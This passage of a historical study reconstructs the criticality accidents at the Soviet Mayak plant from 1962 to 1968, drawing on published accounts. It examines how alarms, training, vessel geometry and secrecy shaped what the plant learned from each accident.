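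On this assumption, a can held 50 grams. Operators usually dissolved five cans at a time and never more than six, which would give 250 to 300 grams. The mass limit also allowed for some variation around the average. But a few cans contained well over 100 grams. The plant kept rich and ordinary scrap in the same glovebox, and the labels were hard to read.

An average from past scrap is useful only if new scrap comes from the same processes. Shortly before the accident, researchers at the plant had been testing a way to make ingots from metal shavings, and their scrap was much richer in plutonium. The first batch of it loaded into the dissolver contained 318 grams of plutonium. Only 11 grams came out in the solution, so 307 grams must have stayed behind. The operators then loaded another 352 grams. McLaughlin and colleagues consider the low yield from the first batch a clear sign that the scrap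 had not dissolved and that the operators should have waited before adding more.

Because the pipes were being repaired, the operators started with acid alone and added the water several hours later, although the procedure called for water first. They also used the wrong amounts. The process required a certain acidity, and the usual way to reduce excess acid was to add more scrap for it to dissolve. The records are incomplete, but the operators probably added more scrap to neutralize the solution. They carried out two further dissolutions and finally used ammonia.

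The dissolver still held 1,324 grams of plutonium. The batches of 318 and 352 grams can account for at most 659 grams of that, so at least 665 grams, about half the total, came from somewhere else, probably from the scrap added later. At 1 percent plutonium, 665 grams would have required about 66 kilograms of scrap, or 13 cans, so some of the later scrap was probably rich in plutonium too.

The operators then switched off the heater and the stirrer so that the solids could settle. About three hours later, at 00:15 on 7 September, the alarm sounded. The dissolver was 45 centimeters across and held about 80 liters, with 933 grams of plutonium in solution. That is nearly 12 grams per liter, well above the 7 grams per liter that Thomas gives as safe in any quantity. The remaining 391 grams were in a sludge at the bottom that weighed 660 grams. The sludge was therefore 59 percent plutonium, although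 the process was based on an assumed 1 percent.

The staff tried to end the reaction from the shift supervisor's room, about 30 meters away. They could not drain the dissolver, but they found that heating and stirring made the contents less reactive. Stirring presumably lifted the sludge and spread it through the liquid, while heat made the liquid expand. When they switched the heater and stirrer off, a second excursion followed at 01:10. The plant's managers and physicists then arrived and kept trying to drain the dissolver. A third excursion at 01:55 set off detectors as far as 150 meters away and threw some solution onto the floor of the glovebox. After that the staff kept the heater and stirrer running until they had emptied the dissolver. The three excursions together produced about 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions.

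### 16 December 1965: a result for the wrong batch

By contrast, the plant had correctly measured the uranium that caused the next accident. The building handled uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, and one area recovered uranium from residues that normally contained less than 1 percent uranium. Under the rules, richer residues went to other areas, which had special requirements. On 15 December a shift supervisor broke these rules by having an operator heat batch 1726, which contained more than 1 percent uranium, in a furnace meant only for poor residues. The operator took a sample but, before the result came back, moved the batch to a glovebox where other batches were waiting to go into the dissolvers.

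The laboratory found that batch 1726 was 44 percent uranium. It recorded the result in its own book but did not pass it to the recovery area. An operator preparing the batches noticed that the result was missing and telephoned to ask for it. The laboratory instead gave him the result for batch 1826, which was 0.32 percent. He wrote this figure on the record card and container label for batch 1726.

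The two batch numbers differed by a single digit, but the results differed by a factor of 138. The wrong figure also looked more plausible than the right one, because the area was supposed to handle only poor residues. Comparing the card with the label would not have revealed the error, since both figures came from the same call. The Siberian Chemical Combine had an accident in 1963 after a similar telephone error.

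The next day an operator loaded five kilograms of batch 1726 into a dissolver 45 centimeters across. According to the label, this residue contained 16 grams of uranium, so the limit of 300 grams would have allowed more than 90 kilograms of it. The five kilograms actually contained about 2.2 kilograms of uranium. Vargo gives the limit as 2 kilograms, which the load would have exceeded only slightly. The 300 grams given by McLaughlin and colleagues is more credible, because 2 kilograms of this uranium would contain more than twice the uranium-235 that Thomas considers safe in water.

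The procedure required at least an hour and a half of heating and constant mixing, but the staff stopped after 40 minutes so that the operator could clean the glovebox before the next shift. He was cleaning it about ten minutes later when the nearest alarm sounded briefly. He had been trained to leave the area if a single alarm sounded, so he went to the control room to find out the cause. The same alarm sounded again when he got there. A few seconds later, at about 22:10, more distant alarms began to sound, until several dozen were going off. This gradual spread shows that the power rose slowly, and McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the solution never became prompt critical.

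The staff followed the reaction on instruments in a building about 50 meters away, where they saw four more excursions 15 to 20 minutes apart. An emergency team arrived at about 23:00. It found that the control room was safe even during an excursion and moved there. The reaction was in either the dissolver or the connected holding vessel. After the ninth excursion, the team remotely added a neutron-absorbing cadmium solution to the holding vessel. A tenth excursion about 20 minutes later showed that the reaction was in the dissolver.

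Draining the dissolver or adding cadmium solution to it would have taken too long, because somebody would have had to work the valves inside the glovebox. The team instead crumpled strips of cadmium foil half a millimeter thick into a ball that would fit through the feed hopper on top of the dissolver. One operator went in for no more than 30 seconds and removed two of the glovebox's gloves to make an opening. Another went in for no more than 60 seconds to unlock the hopper and open its lid. Then the radiation began to rise again, and everyone waited for the eleventh excursion to pass.

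A senior engineer finally went in, put the ball through the hopper, taking care to disturb the surface as little as possible, and was back in about 20 seconds. Orange smoke showed that the nitric acid was dissolving the cadmium, and the radiation fell steadily. The eleven excursions had produced about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions, more than any other accident at Mayak. No one received more than 0.3 rem.

### Why the doses stayed small until 1968

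The accidents of 1960, 1962 and 1965 each produced at least as many fissions as the ones that killed four people in 1957 and 1958. The main difference was that people were farther away when the power was high.

In 1960 and 1965 the solution became critical gradually. The nearest detector sounded an alarm before the power had risen far, and the operator went to report or investigate the alarm. In 1957 the operator had no alarm to warn him away, and in 1958 the power rose too fast for an alarm to help.

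Luck played a larger part in 1962. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been on a break when the reaction began. The glovebox had five centimeters of lead shielding, which weakens gamma rays much more than neutrons. Tests found no radioactive sodium in anyone's blood, so nobody had received a large neutron dose. Vargo writes that the building had no criticality monitoring but also describes an alarm going off, and he notes the inconsistency. McLaughlin and colleagues describe detectors no more than 30 meters apart, and the sequence of events makes sense only if the building had detectors.

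The staff also handled the later excursions well. In 1960 they measured about 14 roentgens per hour near the holding vessel when the three operators went in. Twelve seconds at that level gives

14 × 12 ÷ 3,600 = 0.05 roentgens,

or about 0.05 rad. A minute at the 8 roentgens per hour that the team measured two meters from the glovebox in 1965, shortly after an excursion, gives 0.13. These visits were safe because the staff could read the radiation level from outside, wait for it to fall and agree on each step beforehand.

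### 10 December 1968: plutonium in a floating layer

The 1968 accident began in the basement of a plutonium building, where two large tanks collected very dilute water-based waste with less than one gram of plutonium per liter. Each tank normally held about 800 liters. Researchers in the same basement were testing organic solvents that extract plutonium from water. The original piping had kept these solvents out of the tanks, but after several changes, solvent could reach them by three routes.

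The solvents were lighter than water, so they collected in a layer on top of the waste in tank 2. There they continued to extract plutonium from the water below, as the researchers had used them to do. Nobody knew the layer existed. Both tanks had neutron detectors to track the plutonium, but these were near the bottom, where the designers expected sediment. A floating layer of solvent had caused the fatal accident at Los Alamos ten years earlier.

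On the evening of 10 December, the shift supervisor told an operator to take a sample from tank 2. The sampling device was broken, so the operator lowered a glass vial on a line. The analysis gave about 0.6 grams of plutonium per liter, or 480 grams in 800 liters. This was 80 grams over the limit, and the rules required two more samples. Both contained solvent as well as water. The supervisor had his staff pour off the solvent and send only the water to the laboratory. Later measurements showed 55 grams of plutonium per liter in the solvent, over a hundred times the roughly 0.5 grams per liter in the water.

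The supervisor did not wait for the results. He knew the equipment downstream could not process solvent, and he decided to remove the layer and then move some of the water to tank 1 to bring tank 2 within its limit. The workers drew the solvent through a rubber hose into a 20-liter glass bottle, using the vacuum line of tank 1. They planned to empty the bottle into a 60-liter steel vessel normally used for very weak waste. The regulations prohibited both the improvised equipment and such a wide vessel. The solvent was dark brown, a sign of a high plutonium concentration.

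Two operators collected about 17 liters and poured them into the vessel. They started to fill the bottle again but stopped when water came up with the solvent. One left for other duties. The other asked the supervisor what to do, and the supervisor told him to continue. The operator adjusted the hose, filled the bottle almost to the top and began to pour it into the vessel.

The proportions that McLaughlin and colleagues used to reconstruct the accident imply that the vessel was about 37 centimeters across. At that width, the first 17 liters would form a layer about 15 centimeters deep. The second bottle roughly doubled the depth, turning the flat layer into a compact body of liquid. At 22:35, when the bottle was nearly empty, the operator saw a flash, felt a pulse of heat, dropped the bottle and ran.

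After the accident, the vessel still held 709 grams of plutonium, and McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that another 880 grams had spilled or been thrown out. The total, about 1.6 kilograms, was more than three times what the first sample had indicated for the entire tank.

The alarm worked, but it could not protect a man who was pouring the solution himself. Metlyaeva, Bushmanov and colleagues (2023), in *Features of the Clinical Course of Acute Radiation Sickness of Middle Gravity*, describe his case from the Moscow hospital that treated him. He was 28 and had worked at Mayak since 1965. The vessel was about half a meter away, below him and to his right. Within minutes the right side of his body went numb, and after 25 minutes he began to vomit. The doctors' estimates show how uneven the dose was:

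| Part of the body | Estimated dose (rem) |
|---|---|
| Head | 200 |
| Right arm | 900 |
| Right hand | 2,200 |
| Left leg | 1,000 |
| Right leg | 3,200 |
| Average for the whole body | 400 ± 100 |

McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at about 700 rem. The radioactive sodium in his blood produced 83 decays per second in each cubic centimeter, compared with about 540 for the operator who received about 3,000 rad in 1957, which suggests a dose of about 460 rad if the two scale proportionally. This comparison is only approximate because the neutrons may have had different energies in the two accidents, and figures in rem give neutrons extra weight.

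His bone marrow recovered within about five weeks, after two transfusions of donor marrow, though the doctors doubted that the transplants had helped. The tissue of his right leg and hand did not recover, and surgeons amputated both in August 1969. He left the hospital that October. By then his left leg was swollen, and he later developed an ulcer on his left foot. Vargo and McLaughlin and colleagues report that he lost both legs, so surgeons probably amputated the left one later. He was still alive 31 years after the accident.

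His injuries came from the first of three excursions. After everyone had reached the tunnel, the radiation control supervisor sent the operator for treatment, collected the workers' film badges, which recorded their doses, and warned them not to go back. At 23:50 the solution went critical again, but so weakly that only detectors within 15 meters registered it. The shift supervisor then insisted on returning. The radiation control supervisor refused at first but finally went with him. As they approached the basement room the radiation rose, and the radiation control supervisor forbade him to go any farther. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving the area and went in alone.

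Nobody saw what the supervisor did next. Solution lay around the vessel at the top of the stairs and near a floor drain below, so he had probably tried to carry the vessel away or pour its contents down the drain. Either would have changed the shape of the liquid. His action caused the third and largest excursion, with about 10¹⁷ fissions compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ in the first. He came back to the tunnel covered in plutonium solution. He had received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later.

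Vargo reports only two excursions, with half as many fissions in the supervisor's as in the operator's. The blood measurements fit the later account better. The supervisor's blood had 263 sodium decays per second per cubic centimeter, about three times the operator's 83. The fission estimates from McLaughlin and colleagues differ by almost the same factor.

The supervisor's film badge showed 0.44 rem, but he had handed it over before going back. He did not need to act on the solution, because everyone had already left the room. The managers arrived at 00:45 and drew up a plan, and by 07:00 their staff had emptied the vessel into narrow containers with a long-handled hose and a portable pump. Vargo counts heroic attempts to control a reaction among the likely causes of two unnecessary deaths in the Russian accidents.

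Heroism may not have been the supervisor's only motive for going back into the room. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one fatal accident on a supervisor's excessive concern to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They do not name the accident, but the description fits this one, in which tank 2 was, on paper, 80 grams over its limit.

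## What did Mayak change after each accident, and how long did it take?

Within eight years of its first criticality accident, Mayak could detect a chain reaction and evacuate people. It began replacing its wide vessels on a large scale only after almost 13 years and six accidents. Before then, it revised instructions, trained operators, set up an experiment that killed three people, and replaced a single vessel. The table is based on McLaughlin and colleagues, who mention no change after the 1953 accident.

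| Accident | Main finding | Change made | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | Wrong log, mass limit ignored | None on record | Wide vessels; operators in the uranium building still untrained in 1957 |
| April 1957 | Uranium built up unseen over many batches | Radiation meter on the glovebox, new instructions, more training, plan to measure critical conditions | The glovebox equipment; no building alarm |
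| January 1958 | Tipping a wide tank changed the liquid's shape | Apparatus dismantled, experiments ended | Wide tanks in production |
| December 1960 | Mass limit exceeded, log falsified | Holding vessel replaced with a favorable one | Reliance on mass limits |
| September 1962 | Scrap far richer than assumed | Spill cleaned up; no lasting change on record | Wide dissolvers |
| December 1965 | Laboratory result for the wrong batch | About 94% of process equipment replaced in two to three years | Work resumed within days, before the replacement |
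| December 1968 | Banned transfer into a wide vessel | Solvent research in the building ended | No change to vessels on record |

The plant rarely stopped for long. In 1957 workers took the glovebox apart, cleaned it and put it back together with essentially the original equipment, and production resumed after a few days. The 1962 accident stopped production only for the short time needed to clean up spilled solution. These accidents left the equipment intact, so managers could restart with the same vessels. A burst tank would have forced them to decide what to build in its place.

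### Detecting an accident

In 1953, two days passed before anyone at Mayak suspected a chain reaction, and they did so only because an operator fell ill. In 1957, it took 15 to 20 minutes and a specialist with a portable instrument. The plant then fixed a radiation meter to the glovebox. The meter would have shortened that delay, but it probably would not have revealed uranium building up inside, since routine gamma checks from outside had missed the deposit. It also covered only one workplace, and the building where experimenters lifted their tank in January 1958 still had no criticality alarm.

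The plutonium building where the next accident happened did have an alarm system. McLaughlin and colleagues do not say when the plant installed it, but it was working by December 1960, seven years and nine months after the first accident. Its detectors were set to respond at 0.11 roentgens per hour, as were the alarms in the 1962 accident and those at the Siberian Chemical Combine, another plutonium and uranium site, in 1963. The identical threshold suggests that the two distant plants followed a common specification.

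Mayak's instruments in 1960 could raise the alarm but could not track what followed. The portable meter that radiation staff carried into a corridor 10 to 15 meters from the room went off its scale at 18 roentgens per hour. No device recorded the excursions, and the staff were under too much stress to write them down. By 1965, people in another building could watch each excursion on gamma and neutron instruments, and the emergency team could find the source by pointing detectors at individual vessels.

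### Surviving an accident

Operators had no training in criticality safety in 1953, and those in the uranium building still had none in 1957. The plant improved its training after the 1957 death. McLaughlin and colleagues do not describe the content, but the staff's later behavior gives some idea of it. From 1960 on, everyone went to a known assembly point when the full alarm sounded. In 1962 managers also kept the incoming shift out of the building.

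In the 1960 accident, a single detector began sounding on and off, and the operator decided to leave the room and report it. In 1965, an operator in almost the same position left because he had been trained to. The plant may have learned from the first operator's lucky choice and made it a rule, although no source draws the connection.

The effect was visible in the doses, which stayed below 0.3 rem in the 1965 accident. In the 1968 accident, apart from the two men who handled the solution, only six of 27 people received more than 0.1 rem, and the highest of those doses was 1.64 rem.

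These changes did not make accidents rarer. Mayak had three in just under five years, from March 1953 to January 1958, and three more in the five years from December 1960 to December 1965. Alarms could not prevent accidents because they did not change what was in the tanks. If output grew over this period, the risk per batch may have fallen, but the plant was still having an accident every two or three years.

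### Preventing an accident: measurements and specialists

Mayak's 1957 plan, made after two accidents, was to find out by experiment how much each type of vessel could safely hold. It was the first attempt at prevention that went beyond a single glovebox. According to an account by three IPPE specialists, Frolov, Ryazanov and Sviridov, reprinted in the Los Alamos course book *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997), designers of the Soviet plants in the late 1940s had almost no experimental data on critical amounts, and their calculations were very uncertain. Mayak had filled its buildings with wide vessels on this basis.

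Mayak decided to keep the wide vessels and manage them better. This was cheaper than replacing them and, in theory, quicker, since the apparatus for testing solutions was running about six months after the 1957 accident. The tank the team installed at the end of December could hold more than 400 liters, enough to test solutions over a wide range of conditions. After the deaths in January 1958, the plant dismantled the apparatus and ended the program, which had produced two months of measurements.

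The work moved to IPPE in Obninsk, where Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear program, started a specialized criticality laboratory in 1958. The three specialists attribute this to the early accidents and to plans for new uranium and plutonium plants. They do not say whether the deaths in January were the deciding factor, though the timing makes it plausible. The laboratory went on to conduct thousands of critical experiments. It also wrote regulations and handbooks, developed instruments for measuring fissile material and designed alarm systems, perhaps including the ones with the shared threshold.

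The plants acquired their own specialists under the same program. In 1953 a staff physicist had handled criticality safety part-time, but by 1960 Mayak had a site safety organization. Dedicated expertise therefore dates from about 1958. It is less clear when IPPE gained formal authority over the plants, because the specialists describe the laboratory's founding and later duties but not when its advice became oversight.

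By May 1964, Dubovskii, Kamaev and colleagues had prepared *The Critical Parameters of Aqueous Solutions of UO2(NO3)2 and Nuclear Safety* (1964) for a United Nations conference in Geneva. The paper gave results for solutions of the same uranium salt that the Mayak team had been measuring when it was disbanded. A Soviet handbook existed by August 1967, when an American translation service issued excerpts as Dubovskiy's *Critical parameters of fissionable materials systems and nuclear safety* (1967).

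Better data would have prevented few of the accidents. The 1958 deaths resulted from a gap in knowledge, but from 1960 on, the mass limits were reasonable and the plant far exceeded them, with about 2.2 times the limit in 1960, three times in 1962, seven times in 1965 and four times in 1968. A more exact figure for critical mass doesn't help a worker who is wrong about what a container holds. The measurements were more useful to designers, who needed them to decide how narrow a safe pipe or tank had to be.

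Training operators had a similar limit, because in the 1960, 1965 and 1968 accidents the person who knowingly broke the rules was an engineer or supervisor in charge of the trained operators.

### Preventing an accident: the vessels

A vessel with favorable geometry is shaped to prevent criticality, so its safety does not depend on staff honestly reporting or correctly calculating how much fissile material it holds. Mayak first used this remedy in 1960, when it immediately replaced the holding vessel in which the accident had happened with one of favorable geometry.

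The change protected only one step, because the next vessel, R3, was still 30 centimeters across. Another overloaded batch would have gone through the new holding vessel into R3.

The 1962 accident led to no recorded change of equipment, although it happened in a dissolver 45 centimeters across, about three times the safe width for a pipe of either material. The receiving vessel in the 1957 accident and the dissolver in the 1965 accident had the same diameter.

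Mayak replaced equipment on a large scale only after 1965. McLaughlin and colleagues write that favorable vessels replaced about 94% of the process equipment over the following two to three years. This figure appears in their account of the uranium building and probably refers to that building; they do not extend it to the plutonium buildings. The work would have ended between December 1967 and December 1968, about 15 to 16 years after the first accident.

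The Siberian Chemical Combine moved faster than Mayak. After an accident in a uranium facility in December 1963, it replaced large numbers of vessels between January and September 1964, by which time nearly all of them had a favorable geometry. It finished 15 months before Mayak's 1965 accident. This suggests that a plant could do such work in months, although the two jobs may have differed in size.

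The later accident record suggests that geometrically safe equipment helped. The Combine had three accidents between 1961 and 1963 and only one more by 2000, which involved solid plutonium ingots. Mayak had none after 1968. Vargo judges that such equipment could have prevented nine of the Russian accidents. However, new rules and instruments were introduced in the same period, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the equipment alone. The three IPPE specialists consider the risk acceptable only from the end of the 1970s. Their organization was responsible for reducing that risk, so they had reason to name an earlier date, which makes the late one more believable.

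Even a vessel with favorable geometry needs checking. Vargo describes a 1997 accident at a Novosibirsk fuel plant involving two flat tanks designed to be ten centimeters thick. Both had bulged to about 14 centimeters near the bottom, and the plant was using them for uranium enriched beyond what their certificates allowed.

### Was 1968 a failure to learn?

Many of the safeguards Mayak had learned to use were in place on the night of the 1968 accident. Sampling had detected the excess in the tank, the rules prohibited the improvised transfer, the alarm worked, and a radiation control supervisor tried to keep people out. The shift supervisor overrode or evaded each of these protections, which supports the view that such remedies could do little more to improve safety.

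But the plant had left a 60-liter vessel of unsafe width within his reach because workers used it for very weak waste, and only a rule kept richer solution out of it. Staff emptied it into narrow containers the next morning, so the plant also had suitable vessels. Replacing most of the building's equipment did not protect workers while they could still use the unsafe equipment that remained.

The failure to guard against solvent is harder to excuse. After changes to the pipes let solvent into the tanks, nobody moved the detectors or added a way to detect a floating layer. The Siberian accident of December 1963 had the same mechanism. Solvent collected on top of water in a vessel and drew uranium out of it, and nobody noticed because the level gauges responded only to liquids that conduct electricity. Mayak's supervisor could bypass the rule about vessels, but the layer had formed before he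 broke any rule, and the people who altered the pipes were responsible for preventing it.

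## Who inside the Soviet nuclear complex was kept from knowing?

Secrecy rules separated Mayak's workers by room, building and city, and until the end of 1952 they kept doctors out of the main workshops. Mayak's managers knew about the criticality accidents, and by 1958 so did the scientific head of the nuclear program. The people who handled the solutions learned the least, and poor training explains much of that. It is still unclear whether Mayak's accident reports reached the Siberian Chemical Combine in the closed city of Tomsk-7 or the Electrostal Machine Building Plant near Moscow, which both had process accidents in the 1960s.

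### What the rules allowed

The secrecy rules applied even before a recruit arrived. Valskii (2005), in *100 Months in Chelyabinsk-40*, recalls that an official in Moscow sent him to Mayak in early 1953, soon after he finished his physics degree. The official left the destination out of Valskii's papers and had him memorize an address in Chelyabinsk, where he was to ring the bell and follow instructions. The closed town he reached had no settled name. He worked in the plant's central laboratory until June 1961, a period that includes the first four criticality accidents.

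Within the plant, compartmentalization limited each person to the secrets their own work required. The production buildings stood in small, widely separated groups, each with its own fence and guards. In the central laboratory, a list on every door named the people who could enter. Staff could not discuss their work outside their own room or by telephone, and they often did not know what the people next door were doing. Many people in the town worked solely to enforce these rules.

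Secrecy rules required staff at the plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel to call the materials by the names of ordinary metals, such as "copper" for plutonium and "tin" for uranium. Written workplace instructions used the same names, and new chemists wondered how copper and tin could behave as these materials did. Valskii adds that they soon got used to the code, so it probably only delayed their understanding. But instructions written in this code could not explain a mass limit, because no amount of copper will start a chain reaction.

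Security lecturers warned staff with examples of past breaches. In one, young graduates of building schools had written in letters that they did not understand why they had to add cadmium to concrete. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the remark revealed what the building was for. The offense was mentioning the cadmium in a letter, but the builders evidently did not know why they were using it.

Secrecy could also keep inspectors out. One person in each laboratory room was responsible for fire precautions, general safety and secrecy. Valskii passes on a story about a colleague with this duty who opened the door to a group of strangers. When their leader began to say that they were a commission, the colleague swore at him and slammed the door. He suffered no consequences. Valskii thinks the man's superiors considered this rude but correct, since the security services might have sent the visitors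 to test him. The story is hearsay, but it suggests that secrecy took priority over fire precautions and general safety.

### The operator and the next shift

*The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020), an archival history focused on Mayak's early years, makes the strongest claim that secrecy itself endangered workers. Bochkareva concludes that, because of secrecy, workers lacked important information about some operations and about where equipment and instruments were. As a result, ordinary workers and even the scientists in charge often received excessive doses, and staff could not orient themselves quickly in an emergency.

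In the criticality accidents of 1953 and 1957, the operators knew where their vessels were, but they did not know what foaming, heat or a burst of gas could mean. In 1953 they had clear rules, including one that three of the vessels must stay empty, but they had no training in the reasons for them, which made the rules easier to break when space ran short.

Secrecy may have contributed to the lack of training, since explaining the rule meant explaining how plutonium behaves. But the plant also had only a part-time physicist to explain it. Mayak improved its training after the 1957 death while remaining closed and secret, so secrecy cannot have made training impossible. The plant could already have taught its operators to recognize an excursion in 1953.

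Written records did not last long enough to make up for this. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, operators in the uranium building in 1957 recorded the details of each batch on data sheets, which the plant kept for one month, and copied the important entries into shift logs, which it kept for a year. Managers had relaxed the cleaning rules two months before the accident, and some of the uranium deposit probably formed in the first of those months. By the time of the accident, the plant no longer had to keep that month's data sheets. McLaughlin and colleagues give no reason for the short retention times, which could reflect secrecy or a wish to save space.

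Information also failed to pass between shifts for reasons unrelated to secrecy. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant in June 1958, a night supervisor twice found uranium solution in a glass pipe that should have been empty. Accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement, and the log had no entry about the solution. That afternoon, solution leaked into a drum that operators were filling with water, and became critical. Both supervisors worked in the same part of the building and could have discussed the leak freely.

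### The doctors

Mayak's doctors were better placed than most people to notice a pattern, but for years they had only part of the evidence. Bochkareva found that the plant barred medical staff from the work areas of its main facilities until the end of 1952. The doses measured by workers' individual films remained secret almost until 1954.

These restrictions were in force during the years of highest routine exposure. At the plant that dissolved spent fuel, 600 workers monitored by doctors received an average of 140 rem in 1950 and 190 rem in 1951, when the limit was 30 rem a year. Of 1,119 workers there, 451 had abnormal changes in their blood-forming system. Doctors who could not visit the workplace would have struggled to identify which tasks had caused these changes.

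The first criticality accident happened just after doctors gained access, while the film doses were still secret. The plant learned of it only because an operator fell ill. His colleague, who received an estimated 100 rad, had not reported anything.

The medical records of the later victims were detailed, but Azizova and colleagues published the case histories of the four people injured in 1958 only in 2023. It is not clear which doctors at other closed sites could consult such records before then.

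### From one building to another

The people responsible for the uranium building learned of the 1953 accident in the plutonium building. The plant decided in 1957 to measure critical volumes by experiment partly because it had already had two criticality accidents, so the planners knew about both.

The operators in the uranium building apparently did not benefit from what the plant's investigators had learned in 1953. That year, the operator beside vessel 18 saw foam and a violent release of gas, which the investigators linked to a chain reaction. When gas burst from the filter vessel four years later, again nobody in the room recognized the sign. McLaughlin and colleagues do not say whether anyone had forbidden the managers to share this knowledge or the managers had simply not thought to.

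By 1960 some people at Mayak worked across these boundaries and could compare one accident with another. The head of the site safety organization and a technical specialist came to the scene of the accident that December, and the manager of the safety organization came with physicists in 1962. McLaughlin and colleagues describe what the investigators found, but do not say who received the reports or whether shift supervisors could read them.

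Compartmentalization may have played a small part in the 1965 accident, in which the laboratory telephoned an operator with the result for the wrong batch. Valskii remembers a rule from the 1950s against discussing work by telephone, so by 1965 either the rule had changed, it did not cover such calls, or people ignored it. A caller who avoids naming the material has little except a batch number to identify it, which makes a mistake more likely. However, nobody recorded how the conversation went, and a strict ban would have forced the laboratory to send the result on paper, as McLaughlin and colleagues now recommend.

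### Tomsk-7 and Electrostal

Bochkareva writes that other nuclear sites, including Tomsk-7, used Mayak's experience and so avoided overexposing their staff. She is describing radiation protection in general and does not mention criticality accidents. Her claim is also too favorable to Tomsk-7, where an operator received about 200 rad in a criticality accident in July 1961.

Neither she nor McLaughlin and colleagues say whether an investigation report from Mayak reached Tomsk-7 or Electrostal, or whether one traveled the other way. Several accidents resemble earlier ones at another site:

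| Earlier accident | Later accident | What they had in common | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, April 1957 | Electrostal, November 1965 | Uranium got past a filter and built up as a solid in a vessel connected to a vacuum system | 8½ years |
| Tomsk-7, January 1963 | Mayak, December 1965 | A laboratory gave the wrong result by telephone | Almost 3 years |
| Tomsk-7, December 1963 | Mayak, December 1968 | A layer of solvent drew uranium or plutonium out of the water below | 5 years |

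These resemblances do not prove that the reports never arrived. Staff at the second site may have read one and not acted on it, or acted on it and still made a mistake.

The Electrostal accident illustrates the problem. The plant was converting uranium hexafluoride into uranium oxide powder and used a vacuum to move the powder to a hopper. Two filters were meant to keep the powder out of the vacuum system. On 22 October 1965, the plant restarted with uranium enriched to 6.5 percent instead of 2 percent. Twelve days later, a vessel in the vacuum system became critical. It contained 56 kilograms of uranium, including about 3.65 kilograms of uranium-235. The first filter was missing, and workers had not fastened the second one properly.

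The managers at Electrostal had anticipated this danger. They required every shift to inspect the second filter and to have the water in the vacuum system analyzed for uranium, which took about an hour and a half. They had also planned a third filter because of the higher enrichment, but the plant restarted before anyone installed it. With four shifts a day, staff should have taken nearly 50 water samples in those twelve days, but they took none. Whether or not the managers had heard about the 1957 accident, they already had a rule against the same kind of buildup, so another report would have told them little new.

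A report might have been more useful for the telephone error at Tomsk-7 in January 1963. The laboratory there could state the uranium content of a solid either in grams per kilogram or as a fraction of the mass. A supervisor received a fraction of 0.18, which is 180 grams per kilogram, and wrote down 18. An operator then dissolved seven kilograms, expecting 126 grams of uranium instead of the actual 1,260. A measurement of the solution should have exposed the error, but the laboratory telephoned the result for a different vessel, whose solution happened to be a tenth as strong, so the result matched the expected value. Sending results in writing, with the batch number, is a remedy that takes little effort and is easy to pass on. Mayak's staff were still taking results by telephone almost three years later.

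It is harder to say whether a report could have prevented the July 1961 accident at Tomsk-7, seven months after Mayak's fourth. A radiation alarm sounded in the enrichment plant early in the morning. The radiation control officer could not find the source, and when the level fell within 15 minutes, he allowed work to continue. Uranium had collected in the oil of a vacuum pump in the next room. Almost three hours after the alarm, the operator switched on the pump and caused a second, larger excursion. At Mayak the radiation had repeatedly fallen and risen again, and an officer who knew this might not have trusted the drop. But the first excursion at Tomsk-7 was less than a thousandth the size of Mayak's accident, so he might still have missed it.

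By 1963, Mayak and Tomsk-7 shared an alarm threshold of 0.11 roentgens per hour, which may be a sign of contact between the cities. In 1961, however, the threshold in Tomsk-7's enrichment plant was 0.007, about a sixteenth of that. Tomsk-7 may have adopted the common threshold later, or it may have applied only to certain kinds of building. Even if both sites took it from the same document, that document could have given the threshold without describing the accidents that made alarms necessary.

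### The institutes, the designers and the ministry

Information about the accidents probably reached the central authorities more easily than it reached other plants. The clearest sign that the central authorities knew by 1958 is Kurchatov's new criticality laboratory in Obninsk, which its own specialists attribute partly to the early accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues also conclude that senior managers learned from the accidents, because they funded criticality specialists, experiments and safer vessels. By their count, plants in Russia had replaced more than 95 percent of their unfavorable process vessels by 1968. A program that large would have needed support from above the individual plants.

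Scientists and engineers carried knowledge in and out of the closed cities. Valskii could not work out how his group leader had obtained the drawings for a copy of a Leningrad instrument, since private letters could not even hint at the plant's work. He suspects that a visiting scientist who supervised the laboratory's research helped. In January 1954, after the authorities relaxed the travel ban, Valskii and some colleagues attended a physics conference in Moscow. He then went to Leningrad and collected details of another instrument. When he mentioned who had sent him, a physicist at a second laboratory there refused to show him the equipment, apparently because of a personal quarrel.

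People also moved from the plant to the ministry, so the ministry had knowledge of conditions at Mayak. Arkadii Kruglov, whom Valskii knew at Mayak, later ran the nuclear ministry's scientific and technical directorate for 20 years. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) calls the account Kruglov published in 1994 the first detailed one of how the industry began.

Managers who received safety advice did not always follow it. Bochkareva describes how managers in the early years left washrooms and radiation checkpoints out of building plans, although scientists had recommended them. The managers cited pressure from above to concentrate on plutonium.

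The plants may have received rules back without an account of the accidents that prompted them. The Obninsk laboratory wrote regulations and handbooks, from which a designer could learn how wide a pipe should be. But people need to know what happened, not just a table of safe dimensions, to understand how three full shifts of honest-looking entries can hide an overloaded vessel, or why a supervisor should distrust a dark layer of solvent.

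Regulators could also lose track of what the plants were doing. When the Novosibirsk fuel plant had its accident in 1997, they did not know that the operation's criticality limits had changed 13 years earlier. This gap lasted years after the Soviet Union ended, so old secrecy rules alone do not explain it.

### Hiding a mistake from the boss

State secrecy controls who may read a report, but fear of punishment can also keep people from writing one or lead them to falsify it. The two were closely connected in the early years because Lavrentii Beria, who chaired the committee in charge of the atomic project, also oversaw the police. The 1953 accident happened ten days after Stalin's death, while Beria was still in power.

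According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the two operators kept quiet because they did not recognize the accident and expected no harm from it. Fear could also have kept them quiet, particularly as their shift had broken the mass limit, but only their lack of training is on record. They also note that, in general, investigators seldom reported what operators had been thinking.

The falsified log of 1960 is clearer evidence of concealment. Whatever his motive, the engineer was hiding a violation from people who were already entitled to see the log, so declassifying it would not have helped them.

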